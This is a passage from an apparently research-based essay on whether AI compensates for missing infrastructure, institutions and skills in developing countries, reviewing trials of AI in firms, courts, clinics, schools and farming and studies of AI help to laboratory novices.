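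American firms with 20 or more workers are about twice as likely to use chatbots as similar firms in the developing countries, and three times as likely to use agents or automated processes. This resembles what Comin and Mestieri found for older technologies, which now reach poorer countries quickly but are used less there.

The survey covers only registered firms with at least five workers, so it leaves out most of the businesses that cheap AI is supposed to help. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90 per cent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves.

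Among firms in the six developing countries, exporters and recent innovators were more likely to use AI. Well-managed firms were also more likely to use it, by about 17 percentage points. Good managers may be quicker to try new tools, so we can't tell from this whether AI improved the firms. Non-users most often chose lack of knowledge or cost as their main reason for not using AI.

Poor record-keeping does not always stop firms from starting to use AI. In Nigeria, 21 per cent of firms that mostly keep handwritten records use some form of AI, usually a chatbot on a phone. This is a small case of leapfrogging, because these firms adopted AI without first computerising their accounts. But an AI agent can't chase unpaid bills that are recorded only in a paper ledger, so these firms will find it harder to go beyond asking a chatbot questions.

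### Power, phones and data

Phones need little power, but schools and clinics need more. In 2024, 32 per cent of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lacked regular electricity and 68 per cent lacked consistent internet access.

Most people in the region who are offline already have a mobile signal. By Mousa's figures, only 13 per cent of the population live outside mobile broadband coverage, so new masts could bring at most that share online, and probably far less.

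For the poorest fifth, a basic internet phone costs about a month's income. If the phone lasts three years, that is less than 3 per cent of income a month, so a large part of the difficulty is paying all at once. As with Kenyan electricity connections, credit might help more than a slightly lower price.

Data is a continuing cost. In low-income countries, a five-gigabyte data package costs more than 15 per cent of the average person's budget, according to Mahler and colleagues. Food takes about 60 per cent, so the package would take more than a third of what remains. The price of data is a much bigger obstacle to video lessons than to written advice, because chatting by text uses much less data. If each question and answer used two megabytes, five gigabytes would cover about 2,500 of them.

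Skills are even scarcer. According to the World Bank, fewer than 5 per cent of people in low-income countries have basic digital skills, such as sending email or searching the web, compared with 66 per cent in high-income countries.

Computing power is the most unequally distributed of these inputs, but a local shortage does users the least harm. High-income countries have 77 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity and low-income countries less than 0.1 per cent. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people and 0.6 per cent of the capacity. But a nurse in Uganda can use a computer in Ireland as long as she has a connection. Her country doesn't have to build a data centre first, though it depends on a foreign supplier that may raise its prices or cut off access.

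### Missing records

AI also needs digital records, both to train on and to work from. Mousa cites a 2024 survey of doctors in Bangladesh in which only 5 per cent kept patient records digitally and more than half still used paper. An AI model cannot warn a doctor that a patient reacted badly to a drug last year if the reaction was recorded only on paper.

The shortage of training data leads to wrong answers. One tuberculosis model, which had passed tests elsewhere, flagged only about 25 per cent of the abnormal X-rays in a South African study. The developers of a skin-disease app reported about 70 per cent accuracy on their own data, mostly from light-skinned patients. When researchers tested it on dark skin in Uganda, the right diagnosis was among its top five suggestions only 17 per cent of the time. It never identified fungal infections, the most common condition in the sample. Better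 general-purpose models may narrow these gaps, but someone still has to collect local cases to check.

Small models and voice services get around some of these shortages:

| What is scarce | Small model that runs offline on a smartphone | Large model reached by phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile signal | Not needed after download | Needed |
| Smartphone | Needed | Not needed |
| Internet data | Needed only for download and updates | Not needed |
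| Local computing power | The phone is enough | Rented elsewhere |
| Ability to read | Depends on the design | Not needed |
| Electricity | Enough to charge a phone | Enough to charge a phone |
| Training data from local cases | Needed | Needed |

Neither makes up for the lack of local training data or gives users the resources to act on a model's advice. A midwife with a perfect offline model still needs a facility that can treat the patients she refers.

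### What free advice did for Indian textile mills

Some firms have the machines they need but use them badly because nobody tracks stock, repairs or faults. In the experiment that Mousa cites, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested how much this matters at large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month in each mill identifying problems and recommending changes from a list of 38 standard practices, such as recording defects and maintaining machines regularly. They stayed four more months in randomly chosen mills to help managers make the changes.

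The mills that got this extra help raised the share of practices they used by about 38 percentage points, and their productivity rose 17 per cent in the first year. Those that got only the first month of help raised the share by about 12 points.

Mousa argues that the firms failed to copy these practices on their own because they lacked tacit skill. Bloom and colleagues put more weight on missing information, since some owners had not heard of the practices or did not believe they would be profitable.

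If owners lacked information, a chatbot should help a good deal, because it can explain all 38 practices for almost nothing. If they lacked tacit skill, the mills that got only recommendations are a better guide to its likely effect, and those mills changed about a third as much as the others.

A chatbot could do worse than the consultants did in their first month, when they walked round the mill and found problems that the owner had not noticed. An owner who thinks his mill is well run won't ask a chatbot what is wrong with it. But a chatbot could do better later, because it would still be available in the sixth month, when a manager can't get the night shift to fill in the defect log.

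An AI agent might take over some of the consultants' work in the extra four months, such as drawing up repair schedules, totalling defects and reminding people who forgot. But someone has to give it the figures, and only about three in ten workers at the surveyed firms in the six developing countries use a computer every day. An agent also can't move the stockroom or settle a dispute between a supervisor and the owner's brother.

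Trials of AI itself have had mixed results. The Kenyan business adviser on WhatsApp helped only owners who were already doing well. The World Bank also cites a study of more than 500 start-ups on a training programme. Those that learned how other firms had successfully used AI adopted it 44 per cent more and nearly doubled their revenues. They had ambitious founders and the programme's support, so they were better placed than most mills. Still, the study suggests that firms gain from seeing how others have reorganised their work, which the Mumbai consultants also offered.

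### Courts and tax offices that must act on the answer

Kenya's courts send some disputes to mediators, who help the two sides reach an agreement without a trial. The judiciary began using a predictive algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to more than 1,500 mediators. The World Bank reports that assignments became fairer, more mediations succeeded, and the change helped reduce a large backlog.

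With better matching of cases to mediators, a court can settle more disputes without extra staff or hours. Suppose one mediator settles 60 per cent of family disputes and 30 per cent of land disputes, and another does the reverse. If the court assigns cases at random, they settle 45 per cent overall. If each gets the cases he or she is good at, they settle 60 per cent.

The algorithm helped because Kenya already had trained mediators, records of earlier cases and courts that sent people to mediation. It made better use of this system, but it could not have created one in a country with no mediators to assign.

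France's tax office used AI to search aerial photographs for undeclared swimming pools, and the government recovered about €10 million in property taxes. After officials extended the software to the whole country and to buildings as well, it brought in €40 million within two years. The tax office had the power to act on what the software found, since an official could match each pool to an address and send a bill.

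Elsewhere, accurate detection has changed little. Models can identify fake companies set up to evade tax, and satellites can spot illegal clearing in the Amazon. But the World Bank reports that even very accurate predictions have limited impact where enforcement agencies are short of resources or don't build the tool into their work. An alert about illegal clearing doesn't stop it unless an inspector can reach the site and a court will hear the case.

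An institution can also act too readily on a wrong answer. Between 2015 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority's automated system wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people for welfare fraud, and some of them lost their jobs or went bankrupt. A parliamentary inquiry exposed the system's faults, and the government resigned in 2021. Such mistakes could last longer where courts and parliaments are weaker, so AI can increase the need for working institutions.

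Governments in poor countries have bought little AI for their internal work so far. The World Bank found 338 contracts for it in 19 low-income countries, about 18 per country, compared with 11,156 in 40 high-income countries, about 279 per country. Agencies also use AI without a contract, so these figures miss some use.

### Finding an illness that nobody can treat

AI-assisted ultrasound lets a midwife detect a high-risk pregnancy without a trained sonographer, but Mousa points out that the woman then needs a hospital within reach that has a surgeon, blood and power. The South African breast cancer patients mentioned earlier face the same problem.

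How much the ultrasound helps depends on whether women can get surgery after the diagnosis. Suppose 100 women in each of two districts have a dangerous complication. Midwives used to spot 40 of them in time in each district, and with AI they spot 90. If half of the women referred in the first district reach a surgeon, the number who get surgery there rises from 20 to 45. If only one in ten reaches a surgeon in the second, the number rises from 4 to 9.

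AI has more than doubled the number of women treated in each district, but that means 25 more women get surgery in the first and only 5 more in the second. The second district may not get even those five. If its only surgeon can do four such operations a year, finding more cases just lengthens the queue.

According to the World Bank, AI raised the number of patients that clinics in Bangladesh screened each day for diabetic eye disease by nearly 40 per cent. This saves specialists' time, but screening prevents blindness only if patients can then get treatment.

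Farmers need less capital to act on weather forecasts than on most farm advice, which often fails because they lack credit. In the Indian state of Telangana, farmers who received AI-generated forecasts changed their plans to suit the season. Some increased their farm spending by as much as a third, while others saved as much as $560 each. A farmer who learns that the rains will be poor can save money by planting less, without a loan. The farmers who spent more must have had savings or credit.

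### Where AI has stood in for something missing

Lending is the clearest case of AI replacing part of an institution. Banks in rich countries check borrowers' records with a credit bureau, a firm that keeps histories of past loans. Many poor people have no such history, so lenders now train models on other records, such as mobile-money payments and phone credit purchases. In Kenya, Safaricom used this kind of scoring to target 18 million people outside the banking system. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, used its model to reduce risk by an estimated 70 per cent among the same group of borrowers.

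Credit-scoring models replace the credit bureau's files, but somebody still has to supply the money and collect repayments. People who pay for everything in cash leave no records and may still be refused. Borrowers also don't always gain from credit, as Kenyans who gambled with small phone loans discovered. But where a lack of credit was the main constraint on a farmer, a model that assesses her as a borrower may help her more than one that assesses her crops.

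Attempts to replace other public records have gone less well. In Bangladesh, a system that used mobile phone data to identify poor households for cash transfers was less accurate than traditional methods. Governments without a reliable register of the poor can't yet rely on phone records instead.

More often, AI has helped places do more with the capital and institutions they already had. Offline models reduce the need for data and internet connections, rented computing means a country doesn't have to build data centres, and Kenya's courts settle more disputes with the same mediators. These gains go mainly to places that already have at least part of what they need, such as phones, a working court or a tax office that can send bills.

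AI has not replaced drugs, surgeons or forest inspectors, and there is little evidence yet that it can reorganise a badly run firm. Agents could make a difference in management first, because much of a manager's work is keeping records and following up on tasks. A good test would repeat the Mumbai experiment with three groups of mills, giving one an AI agent, another human consultants and the third only written recommendations.

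## Does AI replace scarce skill? Trials at work, in class and in clinics

It is easier to test whether AI makes up for missing skill than whether it makes up for a missing court or surgeon, because researchers can run randomised trials. Economists call it levelling when the weakest workers in a trial improve most, which narrows the gap between them and stronger workers.

In a study first published in 2023, an AI assistant helped 5,172 customer-support agents resolve about 15 per cent more problems an hour. Novices improved by 30 to 34 per cent, while the most experienced agents improved little. In another 2023 study, ChatGPT helped 444 professionals write better and faster, and the weaker writers gained most.

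Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* that employers had already selected these workers, so they differed little in education. A help-desk trial therefore can't show whether AI helps people with little schooling catch up with graduates.

### An office task in Argentina

To test this, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 in late 2025. The 520 in the less educated group had finished secondary school, and some had done less than half of a university or college course. The other 654 had more education. Everyone read an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, and had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution. They also received a report containing text, a chart and a table. About half could consult an assistant built on OpenAI's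 GPT-4.1, which had the report.

Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI. The table gives scores in standard deviations from the average of less educated people who had no AI.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Email, with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Later questions, people who never had AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
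| Later questions, people who had used AI | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

AI closed three-quarters of the gap between less and more educated people on the email task. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it, so AI helped more on this task than the extra years of study did.

The gap on the later questions narrowed much less, from 0.30 to 0.20, and that change could be due to chance. The less educated group kept a small part of its gain, and nobody seemed to do worse because they had used AI. But the questions came minutes later and covered the same problem, so the results show little about how people would handle a different problem a month later.

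How much people retained varied with how they worked. Among those who asked the assistant for a lot of help, fast and slow workers wrote equally good emails, but the slower group scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on the later questions. People chose how long to spend, so the slower group may just have been more motivated. More educated participants gave the assistant more detailed instructions and were 10 percentage points less likely to paste in its answer unchanged.

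The study's conditions favoured a narrowing of the gap between more and less educated participants. The report contained everything needed to solve the problem, so nobody had to spot missing facts. Participants also needed a personal computer, which excluded many of the people this question is about. With AI, 21 per cent of the more educated group scored close to full marks, compared with 13 per cent of the less educated group, so a harder task might have left a wider gap.

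### Advice for small businesses in Kenya

Running a business is a much less well-defined task than answering an email. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 Kenyan business owners. A random half got a WhatsApp assistant built on GPT-4, and the other half got a standard business guide, which almost nobody used. The assistant answered each question with three to five suggestions. Its instructions described how small Kenyan firms work, so that it would suggest, for example, a savings club instead of venture capital.

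On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. The researchers had planned in advance to compare owners who started in the top half of the group by performance with those who started in the bottom half. The published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that weak performers did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the assistant, while strong performers may have done over 15 per cent better. The loss is more certain, because strong performers' earnings varied so much that their gain could be due to chance.

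Suppose a weak owner earned $100 a month and a strong one $300. With these effects, they would earn about $90 and $345. The assistant would widen the gap between them from $200 to $255, and the strong owner would earn 3.8 times as much as the weak one, up from 3 times.

Otis and colleagues then searched the messages for the cause. Strong and weak performers used the assistant about equally, and a program trained on their questions could not distinguish the two groups. They also received similar advice, with around two dozen suggestions per owner, but they acted on different suggestions. Among weak performers, 39 per cent of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and those with it were about 12 percentage points more likely to do so. Strong performers made changes that suited their business, such as finding another source of power for blackouts or renting out gaming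 equipment in an internet café.

A discount can easily reduce a shop's profit. If a shop buys soap at 80 shillings, sells it at 100 and sells 50 bars a day, it makes a daily profit of 1,000 shillings. Cutting the price to 90 halves the profit on each bar, so the shop has to sell 100 bars a day to make the same profit. If it sells 65, it makes only 650 shillings.

The researchers conclude that strong performers were better at choosing and carrying out advice. This is plausible, but they developed the explanation after seeing the results, and it relies on owners' short descriptions of what they had changed. Money may also have mattered. An owner can cut prices without spending anything first, but has to buy gaming equipment before earning anything from it. HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most* adds that firms in emerging markets often have fewer resources to absorb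 a mistake.

The researchers found the owners of these weak-performing businesses through Facebook advertisements, and the typical owner was 26 and had a college degree. Even educated people with smartphones, who were not among the poorest Kenyans, could lose money by following an AI's advice.

### Who decides what to accept

*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI in a university course, offers a way to reconcile the Argentine and Kenyan results. In the trials where AI narrowed gaps, either it supplied expertise that weaker users lacked or its answers to the task were reliably good. In the trials where it widened gaps or did harm, users had to judge for themselves which answers to accept, and some were not worth accepting.

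The customer-support assistant fits the first pattern, because its makers trained it on the conversations of the company's best agents. The Argentine experiment fits it too, because most participants pasted the AI's entire text into their reply, and the text was usually good enough for that to work.

In a trial with 758 management consultants, AI improved the performance of the weaker half by about 43 per cent and the stronger half by 17 per cent on tasks it could do well. On a task beyond its ability, consultants with AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those without. AI can therefore narrow skill gaps on tasks with clear answers that it reliably gets right, but it can mislead people on tasks where it isn't reliable, especially if they can't tell which tasks those are.

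This rule does not explain everything. Programmers can check whether their code runs, so under the rule the less experienced should gain most from AI. They did in three field experiments that gave 4,867 software developers an AI assistant, but a study using data on more than 160,000 developers found that the gains went mainly to experienced ones. Cruces and colleagues cite both findings. One possible reason for the difference is that an experiment gives people a tool and a reason to use it, while in ordinary work people choose when to rely on it, as the Kenyan owners did.

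If weaker users lack judgement, other help might supply it. In a randomised trial reported in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), people taught themselves a technical subject with or without AI. Those who were good at working with AI gained a great deal, while those who were not gained little or did worse. Giving people concept maps, diagrams that show how the ideas in a subject connect, narrowed the spread in results. Handing out such diagrams may be cheaper than teaching judgement, though somebody has to know the subject well enough to draw them.

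### Performing with AI and learning from it

An employee who needs AI to write a good report may still do well as long as the AI is available, but a pupil who needs it to do fractions has not learned fractions.

The World Bank cites a synthesis of randomised trials of AI tutoring in China, Ghana, Nigeria, Türkiye and the United States. On average, about 30 sessions raised learning by 0.12 standard deviations. Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils in Ghana use through WhatsApp, produced a larger gain of 0.36. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes the World Bank's programme in Nigeria, where teachers guided after-school English sessions with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. Students gained 0.31 on the overall score and 0.21 on their third-term school exam.

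The World Bank equates one standard deviation with at least 4.7 years of ordinary schooling in low- and middle-income countries. By that conversion, the average gain of 0.12 would be worth about half a year, and Rori's gain about 1.7 years. Rori's figure seems so large partly because pupils in these countries learn so little in an ordinary year.

The gain in Nigeria may not be entirely due to AI. The students also got extra lessons and a teacher's attention, and a trial of the whole programme can't isolate the chatbot's effect. The World Bank warns that averages from a few small pilots may be too high. Averages also don't show whether pupils who started behind caught up, because a class can improve by 0.3 standard deviations on average while its weakest members learn nothing.

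Human support seems to matter a good deal. The World Bank concludes that AI tutors work best alongside teachers, with clear goals and safeguards against misuse. In Brazil, a tool that marked students' essays gave teachers more time to discuss structure and argument, and the students did better on a college entrance exam.

In Türkiye, some secondary school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot and others with a version that gave hints instead of answers. Both groups did better during practice than students without AI. When the researchers took the AI away, the ordinary chatbot's users did worse than students who had never had it, but the hints largely prevented this harm.

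Contractor and Reyes tested the difference between performing and learning at Middlebury College in the United States. They gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A random half could use AI, which for nearly all of them meant ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Everyone then took a test without AI and returned a week later for another test and essay, also without AI.

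On the first test, students without AI averaged 56 per cent, and those with it scored 7 percentage points higher. On the second test a week later, the students who had used AI were still 4 points ahead, though that lead could be due to chance. The gain was in the middle of the class, and the share of students with very low scores barely changed. Students with AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which explains part of the gain, but nobody broke them on the second.

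The students' chat records show a larger difference between ways of using AI:

| How students used AI | Share of users | First essay, AI allowed | Essay a week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| To explain or help them think | 61% | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| For both | 27% | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| To write it for them | 9% | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The last two columns show essay quality in standard deviations above students who had no AI. Students who let AI write the essay handed in by far the best work, but a week later their advantage was gone. There were only about six of them, and they had chosen to work that way.

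Trials that assign people to one way of working or the other are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six in which researchers steered some learners towards doing more of the thinking themselves, for instance by making them take notes. This raised later test scores in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

An AI tutor can raise a country's absorptive capacity only if people retain what they learn. If the tutor does pupils' homework for them, their marks could improve without their becoming better educated.

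### Kenyan clinics: better notes, but healthier patients?

Clinical officers, who study for three years and then complete a supervised year, handle most primary care in Kenya. One clinical officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound, a possible sign of a defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day, and credited an AI tool that double-checks her work. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

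The tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. It reads a clinician's notes as they are typed and shows green for no concern, yellow for something to consider, and red for a problem the clinician has to look at before going on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. Clinicians with the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. They made about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits.

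Much of the work was adapting the tool to the clinics. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to ask for advice, and they used it in only about 60 per cent of visits. Penda made the new version run automatically, added summaries of the relevant clinical guidelines, and reduced the red alerts about missing details after they interrupted people too often. The effect grew once Penda began encouraging officers to use the tool.

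Korom and colleagues, who include OpenAI and Penda staff, had independent doctors judge the errors from the notes, but better notes do not necessarily mean healthier patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

A randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), then tested the effect on patients. It assigned 103 Penda officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients with AI and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured AI, but the range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to 1 more. A large benefit is therefore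 unlikely, though a small one is possible.

The officers' work did improve. Experts were clearly more likely to approve of the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes. The model cost about 4 cents per patient to run, and antibiotic spending fell by about 15 cents per patient. The savings more than covered the running costs, but not necessarily the cost of computers and staff.

Officers often left good advice unused, which may be one reason patients did not gain more. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts judged about 92 per cent of the AI's advice safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in only 20 per cent of cases and partly in 57 per cent. The experts thought the officers' choice to follow it or not was justified in only 28 per cent of cases.

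Penda's clinics may also have been too good to show a large effect, since they already audited records and gave officers feedback. Before using AI, Penda had added simple automatic reminders to its records and improved its other quality checks. Within a year, its officers' adherence to guidelines rose from 40 to over 90 per cent. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that less well-equipped clinics might gain more from the AI. They would have more mistakes to correct, but AI Consult works only where officers type notes into electronic records, which many of those clinics don't have.

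### Nigerian clinics: advice that health workers could not judge

At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers with about three years of training tried a tool that had been adapted much less to local conditions. In *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could advise such workers "out of the box", because a tool that needs no adapting is much easier to spread.

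In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had each worker write a plan for a patient, read the AI's feedback, and then revise the plan if they wished. The researchers could then compare the two plans. Workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of patients and were very satisfied with the advice. Academic doctors who later read some of the notes preferred the plans made with AI.

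Doctors working at the clinics, however, saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. With AI, workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more for urinary infections and anaemia, and they did not find significantly more cases of any of the three. The World Bank traces this over-ordering to norms learned from rich countries. Where patients pay for tests or the laboratory is slow, each unneeded test takes money or time from something else.

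The disagreement between the two groups of doctors also matters for the Kenyan results, because the large Penda study relied on doctors reading notes. AI is very good at making a written plan look complete, and a doctor who only reads the notes can't tell whether the plan suits the patient.

Health workers in Kenya and Nigeria had trouble judging the AI's advice. Kenyan officers often ignored advice that experts thought sound. In Nigeria, according to the World Bank, health workers could not reliably tell good advice from bad. More training might help, but it would use up some of the money and time that AI was supposed to save.

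The studies don't establish that local adaptation explains why the Kenyan tool looked better, because they measured different things and neither randomised trial found that patients clearly benefited. A fairer test would randomly assign clinics to the adapted tool or the plain one. The results from the Nigerian clinics show that a general model's advice can read well and still be wrong for local conditions.

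### A diagnosis or a date

Some tools leave users much less to judge. An AI model that reads a photograph of the eye tells a nurse whether to refer the patient, so the nurse does not have to choose among suggestions. The clinics in Bangladesh that sped up their screening used such a tool. According to the World Bank, patients in Rwanda were 30 per cent more likely to follow up a referral when AI graded the image than when they had to wait for a person to do it. This may be because a quick answer is easier to act on.

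Even a narrow task is not always worth automating. When health camps in Nigeria added AI readings of chest X-rays to a tuberculosis symptom check, they found only eight more cases, and screening costs rose significantly.

Farmers in Telangana, India, also got a simple message, a forecast of when the monsoon would start. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 250 villages to receive a forecast, to be offered insurance or to serve as a comparison group. The forecast came about 40 days ahead and was right about 73 per cent of the time when tested against the past 50 years, according to *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run trials on poverty. J-PAL credits recent advances in weather modelling. The World Bank calls the forecasts AI, but they have little in common with a chatbot.

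The value of a forecast depended on what a farmer had expected. The IGC, a research centre for economic growth, reports that farmers who had been too optimistic farmed less and earned less from farming. But they also halved their debts, and many started other businesses, which probably left them better off overall. Farmers who had been too pessimistic grew 22 per cent more but on average made no more profit. Poorer farmers seem to have benefited most.

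The insurance paid farmers if the rains came late but gave them no information about the coming season. Burlig and her co-authors found that insured farmers invested more but did not change their crops, while farmers with a forecast did. So the forecast helped by giving farmers useful information, not just the confidence to take a risk. The farmers with a forecast all got the same date and already knew what to do with it, whereas the Kenyan business owners had to pick from two dozen suggestions.

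### What newer models would change

Nearly all the chatbots in these trials are now out of date. The Kenyan business assistant used GPT-4, from 2023. Penda and Middlebury used GPT-4o, and the Argentine experiment used GPT-4.1, while free users of ChatGPT now get a GPT-6 model. Stronger models make fewer mistakes and can do more kinds of work reliably, so the old trials probably underestimate how much AI helps on average. They may also underestimate levelling, because AI can now do some tasks that it couldn't do before.

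The Kenyan business trial probably overstates the harm to struggling owners. The assistant had only what they typed to work with, and it gave its advice as lists. A current agent could go through a shop's sales records and warn that a discount would lose money. But better advice would help the owners less if they did badly because they lacked cash.

A better model would have given the Nigerian health workers fewer bad suggestions to sort through. It would have had less room to help at Penda, where experts already approved of nine in ten pieces of advice and officers fully followed only one in five. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because models that reason for longer would have answered too late to be useful during a visit.

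For learning, newer models may have the opposite effect. In the theory Contractor and Reyes use to explain their results, students let AI write an essay once its version would be good enough relative to their own. Newer models give students more reason to do this than Middlebury students had in spring 2025, so students today may retain less of what they study.

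## Does AI replace hands-on skill? Laboratory trials with novices

An AI model can write an entire email or treatment plan, but finding a vein or keeping a blood sample clean also takes manual skill. Few studies test whether AI helps people with this kind of work. The best evidence comes from biology laboratories, where researchers worried about misuse of AI have given novices hands-on tasks with and without it. The results also matter to a clinic that needs a laboratory assistant and has nobody to train one.

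### Kinds of tacit skill

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how. The sociologist Harry Collins later distinguished several reasons why knowledge goes unexplained. Experts may not mention some things because they don't realise that others need to hear them. Other knowledge is physical, like a steady hand, and some belongs to a group and depends on how its members work together.

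Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, use a similar division into weak, somatic and communal tacit knowledge. They work at SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks. An AI model could supply much of the weak kind, since somebody has often written it down somewhere, but it can't practise on a user's behalf. Jia and colleagues think the more useful question is how long each skill takes to learn:

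| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Handling equipment and samples | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing a failure that no manual describes | Years |

Expert judgement is a level beyond these, and Jia and colleagues think it is what most writing on tacit knowledge is really about. They argue that treating the whole range as one barrier makes it look higher than it is. Their time estimates come from about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not from a trial. They also note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so many people learn the basics. But those graduates had teachers and working laboratories, and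 the important figure for a low-resource actor is how long it takes to learn without supervision.

### Eight weeks without a teacher

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of what novices could do alone, which the research non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biology or a related science. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

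Participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had five tasks. The three core tasks used low-risk materials to model the steps of building a virus. The researchers told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it. Participants had to find a procedure and choose supplies from a list that included things they didn't need, and they could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

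Active Site gives these success rates in its own summary:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extra) | 10% | 7% |

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group, which is no evidence that AI made things worse. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but each difference could be due to chance. The strongest sign of a benefit was in the cell task, which the AI group finished about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of those with AI succeeded at this task, compared with 63 per cent of those without, a difference unlikely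 to be due to chance.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a drop in success of about a quarter, but they put the chance of some benefit at about 85 per cent.

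The researchers also split the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last one in the DNA task. The headline result doesn't count partial progress, but it might matter to someone who has more than eight weeks.

Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video shows how an expert tilts a dish, which is hard to convey in text. Between the second and eighth weeks, people who had AI came to think it was less helpful, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

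That preference for video may not hold where people can't afford the data to watch hours of it. A chatbot's written answers could help more there, though they would replace the resource novices found most useful.

### What the trial could have missed

The workflow succeeds only if every task does, as in Kremer's O-ring theory. As an invented example, suppose novices have a 40 per cent chance of success at each of three tasks and AI raises it to 50 per cent. Their chance of completing all three nearly doubles, from 6.4 to 12.5 per cent. In groups of about 76 people, that means roughly five successes without AI and ten with it, and random variation could easily hide that difference.

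Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would finish, much higher rates than they saw. With the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6 per cent, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to a completion rate of about 12 per cent) and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17 per cent). The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect, but it provides little evidence about a moderate one.

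The result still surprised people who knew the field. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict it. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30 and 40 per cent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, were closest, predicting 8 and 16 per cent. The virologists overestimated novices even without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

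In some ways the work was easier in the trial than it would be outside it, because novices did not have to buy equipment or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. In other ways it was harder, because they could not study between sessions or ask anyone for help.

A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States looks more favourable to AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task, five with ChatGPT and the internet and five with the internet alone. Three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, four with ChatGPT and three without it had finished. A laboratory test confirmed the intended product in samples from three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the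 other.

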